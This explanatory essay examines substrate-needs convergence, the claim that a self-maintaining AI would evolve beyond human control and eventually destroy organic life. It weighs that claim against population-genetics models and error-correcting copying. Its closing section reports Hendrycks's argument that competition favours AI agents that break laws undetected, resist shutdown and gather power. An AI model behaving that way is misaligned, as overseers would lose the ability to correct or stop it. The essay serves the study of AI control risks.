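# Can humans control a fully autonomous AI that is subject to evolutionary selection?

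## The claim, its origins and the systems it concerns

Substrate-needs convergence is a theory in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. According to the theory, an AI system that could maintain and reproduce itself without people would slowly change under evolutionary selection. These changes would favour the physical conditions its machinery needs, which in the long run would make the Earth uninhabitable for humans and all other organic life. The theory holds that no method of control could stop this once the system existed. Forrest Landry, a researcher and philosopher, devised the argument, and Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have explained it in essays for other AI safety researchers. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an essay series, concludes in its introduction that the only safe course is not to build such a system.

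Landry argues that even an AI with the right goals will drift, because it cannot foresee or correct all the effects of its own parts, and selection works on the effects it misses. Most writing about catastrophic AI starts from a different worry, that developers will build a very capable system with the wrong goals. The usual remedy is alignment, making the system's aims agree with what humans want. If alignment succeeds, a system with no serious rivals should be capable enough to steer the world towards good outcomes. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (Petillo, 2024) points out that this reasoning assumes a powerful agent's intentions determine what happens, which Landry rejects.

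Petillo lists four things that, on the usual view, have to go right. Developers need a reliable way to instil goals and a way to pick acceptable ones. They have to choose goals that suit humanity as a whole, not just themselves, and people have to use the safe systems instead of reckless alternatives. Landry adds a fifth requirement, that a system which starts out safe stays safe at scale and over the long term, and concludes that no system can meet it.

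### Control, autonomy and safety

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines a system as any non-empty part of the universe and a state as the condition of the universe. System A controls system B if A can influence B to achieve A's desired subset of the possible states. For example, a thermostat might switch a heater on and off to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees, which is the desired subset of all the temperatures the room could have.

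Any controller, such as a thermostat, has to keep measuring and correcting. Ellen (2025), in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, describes control as a loop of five steps: detect what is happening, model it, simulate how its effects will spread, compare those effects with reference values, and correct the ones that stray. A team of people, a separate machine or the AI system itself could run this loop. Ellen therefore counts alignment as a kind of control, since an aligned system would still have to track its own effects and bring them back into line with its values. This makes the claim much broader than the common view that humans could not give orders to a superintelligence.

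*On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the University of Louisville computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, illustrates the range of control with a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for a command and takes the passenger to the gym, having judged that a workout would do more good. Yampolskiy objects that delegated control leaves the human no longer in charge. Landry's argument would apply even if people welcomed this arrangement, because Landry denies that the machine could control its own course either.

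*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival definition that places less emphasis on steering the AI. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, although it reliably happens as people would like. Control in this sense requires the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subsystems whose goals agree well enough with the overall one. It is also relative to who has it and at what level, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. Humanity might also keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

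That second possibility matters for Landry's argument. Even if someone proved that nobody could steer a self-maintaining AI in the state-space sense, humans would not yet have lost control of anything they need, by the definition of Chin and colleagues. The proof would also have to show that the unsteered system wrecks the conditions people depend on to live, which is why Landry's argument covers physical needs as well as control.

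The claim concerns fully autonomous AI. *Limits to Control*, a page of definitions that Ellen edited for the research field of that name, applies the term to any assembly of artificial components that persistently learns new functions from its environment, and so maintains and adapts itself, without the need for humans or other organic life. An AI agent that writes and runs its own software falls well short of this definition, because people still mine the ore, make the chips and keep the power stations going. Ellen includes all of that infrastructure in the system, and describes the system as a population of connected parts that wear out and need replacing, more than as a single machine with a single mind. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen (2023) counted any company or economy that had automated its whole chain of production and upkeep as an example. No such system exists today. Other writers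 mostly use the terms artificial general intelligence or artificial superintelligence, but Ellen prefers "fully autonomous" because it specifies a minimum requirement, that the system be general enough to keep itself going.

Safety, by contrast, has a deliberately low standard. A fully autonomous AI counts as safe if its effects leave the environment within the range that humans need to survive, even if people live as paupers or captives. The low standard makes the impossibility claim stronger, because Landry and Ellen claim that such a system could not meet even this standard over the long term.

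"Long term" means forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. The difference matters because, given infinite time, any risk that stays above some fixed level will eventually come true, so a result that relied on infinite time would be little help in deciding whether to build anything. A commenter on Petillo's essay suspected that the argument relied on infinite time, and Petillo replied that the original arguments do not assume it. Ellen's 2025 essay puts human extinction within "at most hundreds of years" of the arrival of fully autonomous AI, on the grounds that software copies itself in milliseconds and factories can reproduce hardware in weeks. These speeds are reasons to expect fast change, but they are not enough to calculate a date. Ellen leaves it to others to calculate the actual rates, and reports that Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg planned to work through some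 of the reasoning at a workshop but got distracted by other discussions.

### No guarantee, or certain disaster

Ellen's 2023 essay separates two theses that need very different support. The no-guarantee thesis is that nobody can soundly establish, by any means, that the risk of human extinction from such a system stays below some reasonable ceiling, say 1 per cent, over the long term. The convergence thesis is that this risk necessarily climbs towards certainty as time passes. If P(T) is the probability that the system has caused human extinction by year T, the no-guarantee thesis concerns what people can know about P(T), and the convergence thesis is that P(T) tends to 1.

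Suppose engineers cannot inspect the foundations of an old dam, so they cannot certify that its chance of collapse is under 1 per cent. A no-guarantee thesis is then true of the dam, but it does not follow that the dam will collapse. If the chance of collapse is one in a thousand this year and halves every fifty years as the ground settles, the total chance over all future time is about 7 per cent. If the yearly chance never falls, the total reaches about 39 per cent after 500 years and passes 99 per cent within 5,000. The engineers cannot certify the dam in either case, but collapse is eventually certain only in the second.

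Anyone who asserts convergence therefore has to identify something that keeps the yearly risk from fading away (mathematically, the yearly risks must add up to infinity). In Landry's argument this is selection, because it pushes in the same direction for as long as the system lasts, whereas ignorance about the system cannot keep the risk from fading.

Published work on the limits of AI control bears mainly on the no-guarantee thesis, and usually on a milder version of it. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that logical limits on deduction rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. Their table of impossibility results also lists the uncontrollability of AI, which they mark as proved without full rigour and only "under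 degenerate conditions". Even if all of this is correct, an assurance of 99.9 per cent might still be possible. Yampolskiy answers that where extinction is at stake there is no such thing as partial safety. That is a view about how much risk people should accept, and it does not show that engineers could never usefully quantify the risk, as Ellen's version of the thesis requires.

### The argument in nine steps

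Petillo's essay, which Ellen helped to edit, presents the argument as a chain of steps. Petillo took no position on whether the argument is true and aimed only to show that it is plausible. The paraphrased steps are as follows.

1. No system can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that modifies itself, through repair, upgrades or copying, causes effects that even a superintelligent system cannot foresee.
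3. Sooner or later those effects include newly learned or newly built parts that act in more growth-oriented ways than the system intended.
4. Selection favours these parts over parts that serve the system's original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals against that constant pressure takes more control than any system of any type can have.
6. Over time, parts that serve their own needs with the greatest efficiency replace the others, and the original goals give way.
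7. Silicon-based machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The system therefore expands and, in the long run, destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever values its builders gave it.

The argument does not depend on whether there is one AI or many, how quickly they become powerful, or whether any of them has a hostile plan. It differs from instrumental convergence, the better-known claim that agents with very different goals will tend to plan for the same means, such as resources and survival, because the growth-oriented parts spread because of their effects, whether or not anything in the system represents growth as a goal.

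Petillo treats step 4 (selection favours growth) and step 7 (incompatible needs) as uncontroversial, and suggests that readers who object to step 4 may really disagree with step 3 or step 5. Steps 1 and 2 resemble the law of unintended consequences. One commenter on the essay granted that some small error is nearly inevitable, but saw no reason that small errors must compound until the whole system fails. The commenter pointed out that people, despite their limits, run many systems with very low failure rates.

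That objection applies to step 5, which several commenters named as the main crux, and Ellen agreed. The step claims that, for every possible design, a system would need more control than it could have. Petillo offers intuitions for this but no way to measure the control needed or the control available, and places the proof beyond the scope of the essay. If a competent system could find and suppress its growth-oriented parts about as fast as they appeared, steps 1 to 4 would describe a maintenance problem. If step 5 holds but step 7 or step 8 fails, the result is a machine population that no longer follows its original goals, which would be alarming but need not kill everyone.

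### Where the argument came from, and the state of the proof

The idea of proving AI control impossible is older than Landry's argument. In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, described what such a proof would have to show, in a passage that both Yampolskiy and Ellen quote. It could show that an AI cannot copy itself onto new hardware, or modify itself, while keeping a decision system that is knowably stable and has a low total chance of failure over many rounds of change. Or it could show that nobody can tie the AI's decisions as reliably to the consequences its programmers intend. Because both options concern what people can know and bound, a proof of either would go a long way towards establishing the no-guarantee thesis but would leave convergence open. Yudkowsky did not expect to see such a proof. Yudkowsky wrote that calling a friendly AI theoretically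 impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, which a single counterexample would refute.

Yampolskiy's 2020 paper shifted the burden of proof to those who think the control problem can be solved. Computer scientists normally check that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable problems before they try to solve it, but Yampolskiy could find no proof, or even rigorous argument, that the control problem has a solution. The criticism is fair, though the lack of a proof that the problem can be solved is weak evidence that it cannot. Yampolskiy is not entirely consistent, writing in the introduction that the paper shows the problem is unsolvable and about a page later that nobody knows with any confidence whether it is solvable.

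Landry's own writings extend the claim to convergence. One of the main ones, the dialogue *No People as Pets*, is about alignment that people try to impose from outside the system. Roman Yen's lay summary of it, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, concludes without qualification that external alignment is strictly impossible in the long term and that any attempt to use such an AI will eventually end all carbon-based life on the planet. In a June 2023 essay, Ellen put the reasoning into terms closer to those that AI safety researchers use and credited all of the technical argument to Landry. A critic in the comments found the scenario plausible but asked why it was logically necessary, as promised, when the machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen answered that the critic was picturing robots deciding what to build, whereas the argument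 concerns needs that no robot has to plan for.

Petillo's summary followed in March 2024. In June 2025 the organisation HΩ arranged a three-day *Limits to Control Workshop* at the University of Louisville. The announced participants included Landry, Sandberg and Yampolskiy. Sandberg's advertised talk on theoretical limits to control was subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?"

Some of the researchers working on the argument claim that it is provably true. They want a proof because the only direct test would be to build the system and see whether people die. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, their call for collaborators on a project that Ellen led, reports that Landry had already formalised the reasoning for both theses, using computer programs and "precise analytical language", but in a form that other researchers could not readily check. Nobody had constructed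 a theorem in mathematical notation.

The project's purpose was to construct one from a toy model that Landry had worked out over five conversations with Sandberg. The model uses functions that turn strings of ones and zeros into other such strings. It describes each function by the complexity of the circuit needed to compute it and by its "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly it scrambles its input. Nobody can predict the output of a very hashy function without running it. Some functions represent the AI, and others represent the alignment system that is supposed to keep the AI's output within a desired set. The mathematical task is to find out when the alignment system must fail. Success would have supported only the no-guarantee thesis, because the organisers left convergence for later work.

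They hoped to have at least one paper drafted by the following April. The reading list for the Louisville workshop included a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron, still marked as forthcoming. In July 2025, according to the field's page, *Limits to Control*, researchers were aiming to discover and verify impossibility theorems.

When a reader of Petillo's essay asked for a link to the proof of step 5, Ellen asked for patience. Ellen explained that the reasoning uses unfamiliar language and has to match how physical systems behave as well as being valid, so readers must understand the premises before a formal version would mean anything to them. That difficulty does sometimes arise with new proofs, but a reader who cannot check a proof has no reason to give it more weight than the informal nine-step argument.

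## How selection could act inside an AI system without anyone intending it

Landry's argument relies on selection as a lasting pressure. Selection occurs when some variants persist or multiply more than others because of their effects. Different kinds of AI systems meet the conditions for selection to very different degrees.

### Lewontin's conditions and three machines

*The Units of Selection*, by the evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), gives the standard list of three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ in form or behaviour (variation), those differences must affect how well the individuals survive and reproduce (differential fitness), and parents that contribute more to future generations must have offspring that tend to do the same (heredity). *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps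 the most commonly cited summary of the theory, but offers two reformulations.

Lewontin's conditions for selection specify no mechanism of inheritance, so culture would serve as well as genes. Selection doesn't require scarcity either, since two strains of bacteria growing in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster. Nor does it require life. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which bare strands of RNA, supplied with an enzyme and raw materials, evolved resistance to a chemical inhibitor. In the inhibitor's presence, the resistant strands doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary strands every 4.1 minutes. Being made of silicon therefore doesn't in itself exempt a system from selection. But as the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* points out, Lewontin's summary is best read as a conditional statement, so we need to check whether each kind of system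 meets the conditions.

If a company trains a language model, freezes its parameters and copies the file to 10,000 servers, the copies are identical. Because there is no variation, deleting half of them would not change what the remaining copies are like. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues more generally that many AI models are monolithic entities that cannot generate heritable variation by themselves. Training a new version to replace the old one introduces variation, but humans then decide what to copy.

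Selection can act on the findings that a fleet of learning agents shares. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents worked at the same time on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents explored different formulations, shared intermediate results and built on the promising ones, and they had a proof in about 88 hours. All three of Lewontin's conditions held, though more for the findings than for the agents. Findings differed, agents took up some more than others, and a copied finding resembled the original. The conditions held only until the job was done, but a fleet that ran for years and kept what it learned would meet them for as long as it ran. Useful findings would presumably spread best, but findings that merely looked persuasive to other agents would spread too.

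In a self-maintaining industrial system, variation is certain, because no two chips or pumps come out exactly alike. Differences in reproduction are likely, since some parts last longer or help the factories that make them run better. Heredity is the doubtful condition. If one pump happens to have a tighter seal, the next pump will share it only if something carries the difference over, such as a tool with the same quirk, a revised blueprint, or a control program that has learned to order that seal. If the factory builds every pump from the same master drawing, the tighter seal is not passed on.

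### What Ellen counts as code

In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen explains how an AI system could have heredity by extending the word "code" beyond software to any stable configuration that has effects in the world and that the system can retain or reproduce. This includes the layout of a chip and the shape of a robot's gripper. It makes sense to single out DNA in a living body because most of the surrounding molecules keep moving and reacting, whereas almost every part of a machine keeps its shape once it is made. Since hardware would build new hardware without human involvement, small differences between existing machines could affect which configurations the system builds next.

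Ellen distinguishes explicit from implicit learning. Explicit learning is change that the machine computes. A scheduling program might calculate that night deliveries save energy and store the new schedule as data that another program could inspect. Implicit learning is change through selection on effects outside the computation. Suppose two batches of motor controllers differ in a way that no sensor has recorded, and one batch causes slightly less vibration. Machines near it last longer, so the production lines that contain it do better, and the system copies those lines when it expands. The system has in effect learned to reduce vibration without ever representing it as a problem. The two kinds of learning also affect each other, because newly computed code persists or disappears according to its effects in the world.

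*Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025), a shorter follow-up by Ellen, warns against confusing this process with an evolutionary algorithm. An engineer can replace an evolutionary algorithm with a better one, but selection in Ellen's sense runs through all the physical interactions of the parts with their surroundings. A control program has only the signals it receives and computes, so even a clever one might miss things that a "dumber" process picks up. That seems right, but a process can affect everything and still affect most of it only weakly.

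According to Ellen, a piece of code can do well by resisting corruption in storage, by helping the assembly that holds it survive, or by getting copied into other assemblies. Copying between existing assemblies is called horizontal transfer. Bacteria do this with DNA, and software can do it far faster. A useful routine could spread through thousands of existing machines without a factory having to build new ones.

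This account also covers a singleton, a single AI system (or tightly coordinated group) that no rival can oppose. One commenter on Ellen's essay asked what it could mean for a single entity to evolve, since selection seems to need a population in which some members die or lose ground. Ellen replied that the singleton would itself be a population of parts, with different configurations stored in different places. Ellen calls all these configurations together the code pool, by analogy with a gene pool.

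Evidence from biology supports this reply. Lewontin reviewed several cases of selection among the parts of one organism. In tumours, some cells escape the usual controls on division and crowd out their neighbours. In a mutant strain of the fungus *Aspergillus*, an abnormal particle in the cell suppresses the normal one, even though a fungus with only the abnormal kind dies. The two kinds stay in balance because selection among whole fungi opposes selection among particles. A singleton would lack this higher level of selection. If its parts began to spread at the expense of the whole, there would be no healthier singletons to replace it, and only its own design could protect it.

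Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that a system can adapt without any population or reproduction, as long as its features vary, some states last longer than others, and each state resembles recent ones in how long it lasts. Arthur's example is a single combination lock with 23 letter wheels and a 23-letter target phrase. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to hit the phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the expected time falls to about ten minutes.

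By this standard a singleton could certainly adapt, but the standard is broad. Arthur also applies it to the ordinary training of a neural network, because parameter values that produce small errors change less and so persist. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) similarly interprets training as variation and selection within one system. Training preserves whatever fits the data, and nothing about it drives the network to multiply. Even if selection does occur inside a singleton, Ellen's argument requires it to favour parts that spread regardless of the system's own replacement rules. If those rules determine which parts get copied, selection favours parts that satisfy them instead.

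### How fast a variant would spread

Yudkowsky worked out some numbers in 2007 to show how slow biological evolution is, and Ellen quotes them in order to dispute them. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, considers a gene whose carriers have 3 per cent more children than other members of a population of 100,000. If *s* is the advantage and *N* the size of the population, the time the gene takes to spread to everyone is

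generations ≈ 2 ln(*N*) / *s* = 2 × 11.51 / 0.03 ≈ 768.

The formula follows from a simple model that Arthur also uses. If a fraction *p* of the population carries the gene, each generation adds about *s* × *p* × (1 − *p*) to that fraction. Growth is slow while carriers are rare, fastest when they make up half the population, and slow again when few non-carriers remain. In this model the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rises by *s* each generation. It starts near −ln(*N*), when there is one carrier, and reaches about +ln(*N*) when one non-carrier is left, so the whole rise takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. Population size has little effect on the wait, which is 875 generations for 500,000 members, but halving the advantage doubles it.

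All this assumes that the gene survives the early period when few individuals carry it. A single carrier can easily die without children, and the gene's chance of surviving this period is only about 2*s*, or 6 per cent for an advantage (*s*) of 3 per cent. In a population of a million, with one copying error per 100 million letters of DNA, the same mutation appears about once every hundred generations. On average it would need about 17 appearances, or some 1,700 generations, before one of them survived.

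The 2*s* rule comes from the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and is only an approximation. In simulations reported in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, with 250,000 individuals and 200,000 repeats for each value of *s*, the results followed the rule closely for small advantages and departed from it for larger ones. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, which divides 2*s* by the variance in the number of offspring. This variance is close to 1 in the standard model, but the correction could matter a lot for machines. If a factory replaces worn parts almost one for one, the variance is low and luck plays a smaller role. At a variance of 0.5, the 6 per cent becomes 12 per cent. If software spreads in bursts, with one version copied to a million machines and most versions not copied at all, the variance is very high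 and mostly chance determines which variant spreads. At a variance of 100, the 6 per cent falls to 0.06 per cent.

### Which of Ellen's objections change the result

Ellen first objects that variants have no stable advantage, because their effects depend on the surrounding code and the state of the world. For example, two copies of the sickle-cell gene cause a serious disease, but one copy protects against malaria, so the gene helps people in malarial regions and is a burden in an American city. Biologists would agree, but the calculation can allow for a changing advantage. The log-odds rise or fall each generation by whatever the advantage is at the time, so the long-run result depends on the average. A variant that gains 3 per cent half the time and loses 3 per cent the other half ends up roughly where it started. There are exceptions, such as a rare drought that only the carriers survive,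 but a changeable advantage usually makes selection slower. This is a slight problem for the convergence thesis, which requires the same sorts of effects to be advantageous in almost every context for centuries. Ellen proposes the physical needs of the hardware as that constant factor.

The objection that variation need not be random is much stronger. The mutations in Yudkowsky's essay are copying errors, whereas a learning system would rewrite its code on purpose and reuse pieces that had worked elsewhere. In one of the essay's examples, gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only alongside gene A, which 1 per cent of the population carries. B's average advantage is then 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent, so in practice A has to spread first. A human programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, and a system with that ability would not be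 limited to 3 per cent improvements that arrive one at a time.

Lo and Zhao mathematically compare these modes of adaptation in a population whose environment has changed. With selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. With inherited learning, the time no longer depends on how rare that behaviour was at the start. Agents that also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best adapt fastest, if their learning is effective enough.

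But in the same model, intelligent variation can also mislead. Agents that test themselves against the wrong target converge on the wrong behaviour, and more search only gets them there sooner. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct them, though perhaps slowly. Lo and Zhao treat growth as the true objective and the faulty test as the danger. Landry worries about the reverse case, in which the internal test represents what people want and growth is the danger. On that reading, the model supports Landry's view that selection can override a system's internal aims, but it also suggests that this could take a long time.

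*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each line receives. Descendants can differ radically from their parents, so the model replaces small, reversible mutations with an endlessly branching tree of programs. Fitness need not rise in this model, because a line of AI systems could keep designing less successful descendants forever. Harris proves that fitness converges on the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, whose descendants stay the same.

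Ellen's remaining objection is that machines copy quickly. The formula counts generations, so this leaves the 768 alone but changes the calendar time dramatically.

| What counts as a generation | Assumed length | Time for 768 generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human parents to children | 25 years | 19,200 years |
| Hardware that stays in use until it wears out | 5 years | 3,840 years |
| Hardware replaced as fast as factories can make it | 3 weeks | 44 years |
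| Software copied from machine to machine | 1 second | 13 minutes |

The three-week row matches the factory speeds Ellen emphasises. But the five-year row is probably more realistic for a mature system, because a generation passes only when new parts make up a large share of the population. Fast factories speed up selection while the system is growing, or if it scraps parts that still work.

These figures allow a rough check on Ellen's claim that extinction would follow within hundreds of years. In a population of a quadrillion parts of one type, a new variant might appear once and survive the early period when chance could eliminate it. With five-year generations, it would have to leave about twice as many copies per generation as its rivals to take over within 500 years. With three-week generations, an advantage of 0.8 per cent would be enough. The timescale is therefore plausible for hardware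 in a fast-growing system, doubtful for hardware in a settled one, and easily long enough for software.

Yudkowsky remarked that genes have to do all their own spreading, with no "Evolution Fairy" to notice a good one and hand it out to everybody. Software can have an update server that does this, putting a new version on every machine overnight, in one generation instead of 768. This makes selection faster, but also easier to interrupt, because the system can inspect each version at the server before release.

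### Any selection, and adaptation that accumulates

Ellen argues that evolution in a fully autonomous AI is unavoidable, because denying it would require assuming that none of quadrillions of variants ever has any advantage. The chance that all of them are always exactly neutral is effectively nil. This is correct as a claim that some selection would occur.

It is also a very weak claim, since the same could be said of stars. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, notes that stars that burn out early are less likely to be visible in the night sky. That is a kind of selection, but stars do not pass on their longevity to other stars, so nobody expects astronomers to find stars with intricate internal machinery for burning longer. Arthur gives the example of granite, which weathers into quartz sand as its other minerals dissolve. Weathering filters a fixed stock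 of material, and no amount of filtering will produce adaptations in the sand.

Yudkowsky argues that much more is required for selection to produce complex adaptations. Entities must replicate, and they must differ substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce, and the two must stay correlated. They must pass on those characteristics accurately over many generations. A significant fraction of the population must be newly born at frequent intervals, and all of this must continue through many rounds. Companies compete and sometimes spin off new companies, but Yudkowsky argues that a spin-off resembles its parent so loosely that the effects of selection would fade after a few generations.

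The advantage also has to be large enough to outweigh chance. A variant with no advantage still has a 1 in *N* chance of taking over a population of *N*, and an advantage makes a real difference only if it raises the odds well above that. *The Case for Junk DNA* states the usual rule that a variant behaves as if it were neutral when its advantage, *s*, is smaller than 1 divided by the "effective" population size, which is typically much lower than the actual number of individuals. In an effective population of 1,000, an advantage of 0.01 per cent is a tenth of that threshold, so the variant behaves as if it were neutral. In an effective population of a million, the same advantage is a hundred times the threshold.

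Ellen's large numbers do help, since a quadrillion interchangeable parts would lower the threshold to 10⁻¹⁵. But not all parts are interchangeable. A pump can't replace a chip, and a million machines that always receive the same update behave more like one individual than a million. Tiny advantages also take a very long time to spread, even when they beat chance. Yudkowsky imagines a microscopic machine that copies itself every 999.99999 seconds when the others take 1,000, an advantage of one part in 100 million. That is far above the threshold for a trillion such machines, but by the spread formula the variant would need about 5.5 billion generations to spread. At 1,000 seconds each, that is roughly 175,000 years, and the machines would have to keep dying and being replaced throughout.

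Selection can also cause trouble without cumulative adaptation. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described self-copying machines that replicate until a separate circuit stops them. If one machine loses the circuit, its descendants multiply exponentially while the others stop replicating. This requires only one mutation and one step of selection. The example is a good reason to distrust any design with only one mechanism for stopping replication. It gives less support to the convergence thesis, because designers can foresee this kind of failure, whereas Landry's argument depends on a long series of changes they cannot foresee.

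### Copying too good to evolve

Yudkowsky's main argument is that engineers could deprive selection of the variation it works on. The argument uses an equation by George Price, which Harris gives in its full form. Let *z* be some characteristic, *w* the number of copies an individual leaves relative to the average, and *z*′ the average value of the characteristic among those copies. Then

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average of *w* × (*z*′ − *z*).

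The first term, selection, is a covariance. It measures how much two quantities vary together, so it shrinks towards zero if either hardly varies. The second term measures changes between parent and copy. Near-perfect copying reduces both terms, because the machines stay almost identical to one another and their copies match them.

Yudkowsky cites a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the instructions that self-copying devices use. Flipping one bit would then scramble the whole decrypted text, and the device could build nothing. A reader suggested a simpler method, a checksum, which is a short number computed from a file. If the checksum is just the sum of the numbers in the file, then 4, 7, 2 has the checksum 13, and the machine rejects a copy that reads 4, 7, 3 because it adds up to 14. A sum misses errors that cancel out, as in 5, 6, 2, but a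 good 256-bit checksum would let a random error through only about once in 10⁷⁷ corrupted copies. Another reader pointed out that an error in the checking routine itself might produce a machine that still works but no longer checks, whereas a machine with a broken decryption routine cannot read its instructions at all.

Living things have never copied themselves as accurately as computers can copy well-protected software. According to the drift-barrier hypothesis, which *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* examines, this is because natural selection stops improving the accuracy of copying once the benefit of fewer errors is too small to outweigh chance. Engineers can add more checks, so evolution in organisms is a poor guide to what would happen to such software. One of Ellen's commenters made a similar point, that computers already copy software perfectly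 countless times a day.

Ellen accepts this for flipped bits, which a machine can correct by comparing them with a stored reference. But a fully autonomous AI has to keep changing. When it learns a new routine and saves it, the new file gets a valid checksum because the system meant to write it. The checksum can confirm that later copies match the file, but not what the routine will do once it is running a factory. The system also has no reference copy of a lesson it has just learned. Ellen points out that even a fixed neural network can contain harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and that detecting it can be computationally intractable.

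Repair introduces variation outside the software. A plant might switch to a different grade of copper, recalibrate a worn tool or move a machine to another line, all without corrupting any files. Yudkowsky anticipated something similar, assembly errors that reproduce themselves, which he called "prions". For example, a robot arm that fails to place one carbon atom might build arms with the same fault. He expected such errors to matter little because they would barely affect the rate of reproduction. That is reasonable for devices that are identical almost to the atom, but a chip factory with thousands of adjustable settings has much more room for variations that affect output.

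Accurate copying therefore removes one source of variation, but learning and repair can still introduce changes. Whether those changes would build up depends on whether later machines inherit them. Another commenter on Ellen's essay suggested a system in which an unchanging core, protected by redundant copies, directs adaptable machines that have no autonomy of their own. If every replacement machine started from the core's master files, the old machine's quirks and lessons would be lost with it, so very little would accumulate even if the machines varied a lot. Ellen argues that any controller would have to keep learning to manage a changing world, so the core would change too.

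The fixed core looks like the best available design for resisting selection, but a system that discards what its machines learn loses much of the adaptability it needs to survive without people. Changing too quickly also blocks adaptation. Arthur describes an error threshold, beyond which features change so fast that improvements vanish before anything can build on them, and a system that constantly rewrote all of its parts might cross it. Selection can accumulate changes only between these extremes, where changes last long enough and are copied accurately enough. At least some parts of a working autonomous system would probably fall in that range, since learning is of little use to a system that cannot keep and share the results.

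## Who does the selecting: breeders, competing firms or open environments

Selection can build up changes in any direction, including directions that suit people. Dog breeders have long killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient as a result. Lewontin's conditions all hold for these dogs, since they differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and temperament affects how many puppies a dog leaves. So if a population of AI systems meets the same conditions, we can infer little from that about whether it will become dangerous. We also need to know what determines which variants multiply, which could be a developer's judgement, the market, or an environment that nobody manages.

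### Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among companies and armies will probably make selfish AI agents the most influential ones, even if some developers build considerate agents. The argument begins with Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI agents will vary, because an army and an advertising firm want different things from them. New agents will resemble old ones, because developers adapt existing models, and reuse architectures and training data even when they train from scratch. Customers will adopt some agents more than others. These claims are plausible, but the same conditions hold for dogs bred by humans, so they don't by themselves show that selection will escape human control.

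Hendrycks claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and override what developers intend. Suppose a company checks everything its advertising agent produces. After a year without a correction, it saves money by ending the checks. Later it tells the agent to run a new campaign and gives it access to a bank account. Competitors that keep their human checkers have higher costs and fall behind.

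The evidence for this premise comes from the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The deep learning systems that replaced such programs perform much better, but even their makers often cannot explain or predict what they do. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that humans have lost control of selection, because developers could see what they were giving up.

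Hendrycks's argument also depends on the premise that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males so that the mother will mate again sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfishness in AI agents too. An agent with orders not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one with orders never to break it, so it will do better whenever it could gain from an undetected crime. A company is also more likely to switch off an agent that is easy to remove than one its daily operations depend on. Animals sometimes evolve altruism, mainly towards relatives or partners who can return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that very advanced AI would have such reasons to treat humans well. If selfish agents also became more intelligent than people, they could anticipate attempts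 to restrain them.

Much of this depends on the word "selfish", which Hendrycks uses for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends anything. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless is often selfish in this sense, and presumably a tractor that replaces farm workers is too. Selection favours this kind of selfishness almost by definition. But Hendrycks's conclusion requires agents that resist shutdown and gather power, which is a much narrower category.

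### Domestication and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover any selection, including deliberate breeding, whereas the predictions about selfishness come from animals that evolved without anyone choosing among them. Boudry and Friederich grant that the difference matters little to the general theory, but argue that it is crucial to what kind of AI we should expect.

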